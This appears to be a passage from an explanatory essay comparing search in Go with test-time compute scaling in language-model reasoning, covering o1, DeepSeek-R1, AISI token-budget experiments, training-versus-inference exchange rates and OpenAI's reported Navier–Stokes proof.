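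DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into these problems while developing its reasoning model R1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues describe an attempt to copy AlphaGo's method by splitting answers into steps and searching through them with MCTS. There were far too many possible continuations, so the team limited how many the search could explore from each step, but then the model tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The search also needed a second model to score unfinished answers, and the team found it very difficult to train an accurate enough one. Without reliable scores, they couldn't repeat AlphaGo Zero's cycle, in which better searches train a better network. MCTS could still improve answers at test time when paired with an already trained scoring model, so the negative result mainly concerns using search to keep improving the model.

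Jang explains that AlphaGo Zero's selection rule fits language badly because it relies on the search returning to the same moves many times. A language model will almost never write the same long step twice, so the visit counts carry little information and there is no average to correct a bad first score. Jang adds that the rule might favor thoughts that are obviously correct but don't help solve the problem.

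Still, Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "the jury is still out" on tree search for language models. Jang thinks it is more promising for mathematics than for a business negotiation, because a mathematician can often back up and see which paths seem good. Jang also agrees that language models already do something like human reasoning without building an explicit tree.

Brown can accept nearly all of this. He claims that language models will gain a lot from thinking longer, not that MCTS will work for them. His own poker programs needed a different kind of search. DeepSeek's failure and Jang's explanation are therefore evidence against MCTS, which his argument doesn't rely on.

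A stronger version of the objection does apply to Brown's claim. Search may bring such large gains in Go because the program has exact rules and dependable evaluations, and a method without them would then bring smaller gains. The poker results don't rule this out, since poker also has exact rules and a clear payoff at the end of each hand. MuZero partly counters the objection, because in Go its learned model supported search as well as the exact rules did. A program can therefore do without a perfect simulator if its own predictions are good enough. But MuZero learned those predictions from a huge number of games played under the real rules, and in Atari, where its predictions were probably less accurate, most of the benefit of search disappeared. Brown's claim is therefore most plausible for problems where a language model can check its steps about as reliably as MuZero can evaluate a Go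 position, such as a calculation it can repeat or a program it can run.

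## What reasoning models show about the comparison

OpenAI's o1 gave early evidence that a language model can learn to correct its own steps in ordinary text. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI trained o1's chain of thought with reinforcement learning, and that the model learned to fix mistakes and to try another approach when the current one wasn't working. OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm or say exactly which outputs it rewarded.

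Hunter Lightman, who worked on o1 with Brown, told Sequoia Capital that the team was convinced after an early version beat their purpose-built mathematics systems. Its chains of thought also helped convince them, because they included passages where the model wrote that a step was wrong, went back and tried another approach. Lightman had doubted that a model that writes one token at a time would ever do this. It meant o1 could abandon a bad line of reasoning without a search tree.

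One of the charts OpenAI published with o1 closely parallels AlphaGo Zero's two ratings. It plots o1's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematics students, against test-time compute. Accuracy climbs in a nearly straight line from roughly 20% to 80%. The compute axis is logarithmic and has no numbers, but its spacing implies that compute increases about a hundredfold.

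On a logarithmic axis, each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. If 100 times the compute adds 60 percentage points, each additional 10 points multiplies the compute by about 2.15. Suppose a score of 20% costs $1 per problem. A score of 70% then costs about $46 and a score of 80% costs $100, so going from 70% to 80% adds more to the cost than going from 20% to 70%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discusses how charts like this can hide the cost.

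Treating the exam as an opponent converts o1's gain to Elo points. Raising its score from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, which corresponds to about 480 Elo points. That is about 72 points per doubling of compute, close to what AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero gained from search in chess and about half of AlphaGo Zero's average. The conversion is rough because an exam mixes easy and hard problems.

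The better-known comparison from the same release is less controlled, because the two models differ in training as well as thinking time. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12% of the AIME problems, and o1 solved 74%. Since o1 scored only about 20% with the least thinking time on the chart, most of its lead seems to depend on long chains of thought, which the new training made useful.

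### How far the gains continue

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) separates models that improve only up to the amount of thinking they did in training from models that keep improving beyond it, an ability Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". For example, if both types were trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens, only the second would do better with a million tokens at test time than with 100,000. A few unusually long training tasks could distort the measure, so Tillman sets the cutoff at the task size that covers 99% of the training compute.

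On this account, o1 and DeepSeek's R1 belong to the first type, and AI companies have begun to master the second type only in the past year. MuZero could already do it in Go in 2019. Early reasoning models therefore lacked one of the properties that made search valuable in Go.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that larger compute budgets used to make little difference in its cybersecurity tests because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, recent models have productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

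*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, broader experiment by AISI staff, who gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the software summarized their earlier work when it became too long. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the range where the usual budget is a range.

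| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Increase | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
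| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. When the comparison starts at one million tokens instead, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% at ten million. This doesn't explain HealthBench's small gain, since HealthBench had by far the largest increase in budget. The FrontierMath result is promising but uncertain, because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

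The clearest continuing gains are in cybersecurity, where AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on the main set of cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

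Similar curves do flatten in other data. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models released in successive half-years and found diminishing returns in every period, although the budget at which scores peaked generally grew from one period to the next. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much recent progress is compute extrapolation, meaning gains from using more compute per task than in training, because AI companies don't publish how much compute they use per task in training. A model that can use 50 million tokens on a task may have been trained on tasks that used as many.

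### The exchange rate for language models

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that on three science and mathematics benchmarks, a model that doesn't reason would need about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research organization, had earlier studied inference methods more broadly. They estimated that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of about 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute at inference.

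Ruiloba Portilla's own data fit that range. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed roughly 111,000 tokens to score 70% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14.

A factor of 14 is close to the 15 that Jones measured in Hex. This may well be a coincidence, because Ruiloba Portilla grouped together the best models from different developers, and counting tokens doesn't account for smaller models using less compute per token. Taken at face value, these rates mean that matching a 100,000-fold increase in training would take between 600,000 and 10 million times as many tokens, but the curves flatten long before that.

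The figure from a controlled 2024 comparison is also modest. According to the online guide *Test-time compute*, Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar showed that a small model with a thinking budget could beat a model 14 times larger at the same total compute.

The estimate closest to Brown's figure of 100,000 comes from o1's charts. Accuracy rose about half as steeply with training compute as with test-time compute. Matching a hundredfold increase in test-time compute would therefore take about 10,000 times as much training compute, if the trend continued that far. But the training chart counts only reinforcement learning, which came after the much larger amount of training on text. If reinforcement learning made up 1% of o1's training compute, multiplying it by 10,000 would make the total about 100 times larger. When all of a model's training is counted, none of these estimates comes near 100,000.

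For some tasks, an exchange rate doesn't make sense. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that a software project takes at least as many tokens as a concise version of the code. No amount of training lets a model write a 50,000-token program in 1,000 tokens. Go has no such minimum, because the raw network can choose a move, good or bad, after a single evaluation.

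### Tasks without an answer key

Brown argues that reasoning models are useful even where a program can't check the answer. In the 2025 interview with Latent Space, he cited Deep Research as an existence proof. This OpenAI tool searches the web and writes a report, and it does the job well even though there is no answer key for the best possible report.

The tool proves that reasoning models can do valuable work without a checkable final answer. It is weaker evidence that more thinking time improves that work, because much of the tool's extra compute goes into finding and reading sources, and a model can check many of the individual steps, such as whether a page contains a date. A test closer to the Go comparison would have one model write reports with several compute budgets and ask readers to rank them blind.

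OpenAI ran blind comparisons of o1-preview, the early release of o1, against GPT-4o, though it did not vary the test-time compute budget. Human trainers strongly preferred o1-preview's answers in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks.

On HealthBench, extra tokens barely raised scores, but McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit several answers and counting the best one added about 14 points, with most of the gain coming within three submissions. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell sharply, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. This is what Brown's generator-verifier gap would lead us to expect on a task where judging an answer is nearly as hard as writing it. Other explanations are possible, including gaps in the models' medical knowledge and the limits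 of the language model that graded the answers.

Repeated attempts can help much more when models get reliable feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 9.3 points when the models received no information about their answers and 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct. The effect of feedback was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro and wasn't statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. One likely reason is that a model working on software can run the code itself, so it already has some feedback.

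The same pattern appeared in a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further for programming. With 50 submissions per problem at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it scored 213 points when software selected its most promising programs and would have averaged 156 with random selection. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. That result relied on the contest's grader to check the programs, and medical answers can't be checked by trying thousands of them on a patient.

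### Longer thinking or larger tasks

A model may use more tokens because it reasons longer about the same problem or because the problem is bigger. Greenblatt argues that only the first should count as inference scaling, and proposes comparing the model's cost with what a human would charge. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $5 that a person would do for $100. If the next model does a ten-hour task for $50, it uses ten times the compute, but the cost is still 5% of the human price, which is now $1,000. If the longer task costs $500, the cost rises to 50% of the human price, and Greenblatt would count that increase as inference scaling.

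Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar relative cost. The gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad is a likely exception, because it probably used much more compute relative to human effort.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, replied that cost curves from the evaluator METR looked different. Some models' time horizons seemed to grow as fast as the fifth power of compute before levelling off, and several models' curves crossed. Greenblatt answered that these curves come from cutting agents off partway through, so an agent that would have worked differently on a small budget looks worse than it should. Ord agreed that this was a good point, so the METR curves don't settle the disagreement.

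In AISI's later cybersecurity results, the time horizon grew about sevenfold when the token budget rose twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million. The budget per hour of human work therefore rose from about 1.25 million tokens to 3.6 million. Under Greenblatt's definition, longer tasks account for a factor of seven in the budget increase, and inference scaling for a factor of nearly three. This is a rough estimate, and the split could be quite different in practice, because the figures are maximum budgets, not average use. In Go, by contrast, the task is always to choose one move, so the whole 2,130-point gap counts as inference scaling.

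A model can also use compute to make more attempts, but this often works less well than thinking longer. Taking a majority vote among 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, but its GPQA score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones at the same total budget. Ten attempts scored 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 42% for one, but did only slightly better on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse with ten. These scores count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which overstates the benefit of the shorter attempts when nobody can tell which one is right.

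Training affects how much a model gains from extra test-time compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together, one with about nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, though the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. McFadyen and colleagues found that, when given large budgets, newer models solved more tasks and usually solved them more reliably. Training and thinking time partly substitute for each other but also make each other more valuable, so it is hard to state a single exchange rate between them.

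### The Navier–Stokes proof

In Sequoia Capital's interview about the Olympiad result, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's researchers still saw a large gap between competition problems and research breakthroughs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

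About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each, which is well within the range that AISI now tests. One agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years to use as many tokens. Brown told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this delay is the reason to use many agents, even though no single agent has all the context.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual cost may be quite different, since it used an unreleased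 model.

That model was also "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", so the proof doesn't isolate test-time compute in the way AlphaGo Zero's ratings do. Brown's informed guess is that the strong underlying model deserves most of the credit and the multi-agent work at most 10%, though he acknowledges that the science of multi-agent scaling at this size isn't very good. Checking this would take at least two more runs, one with a single agent using the same model and one with GPT-6 Astra using all 130 billion tokens. Even if the agents' collaboration contributed little, thinking time could still have mattered a lot, because each agent also did a lot of thinking on its own.

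The agents had some help in choosing where to look, because OpenAI started the project after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. A dispute over credit followed. Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. GPT-6 Astra needed only another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

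Brown used to ask how much people would pay for the inference needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A proof produced with AI followed in November 2026, but the amount of compute it took doesn't seem to be public. The closest answer so far is the few million dollars for Navier–Stokes.
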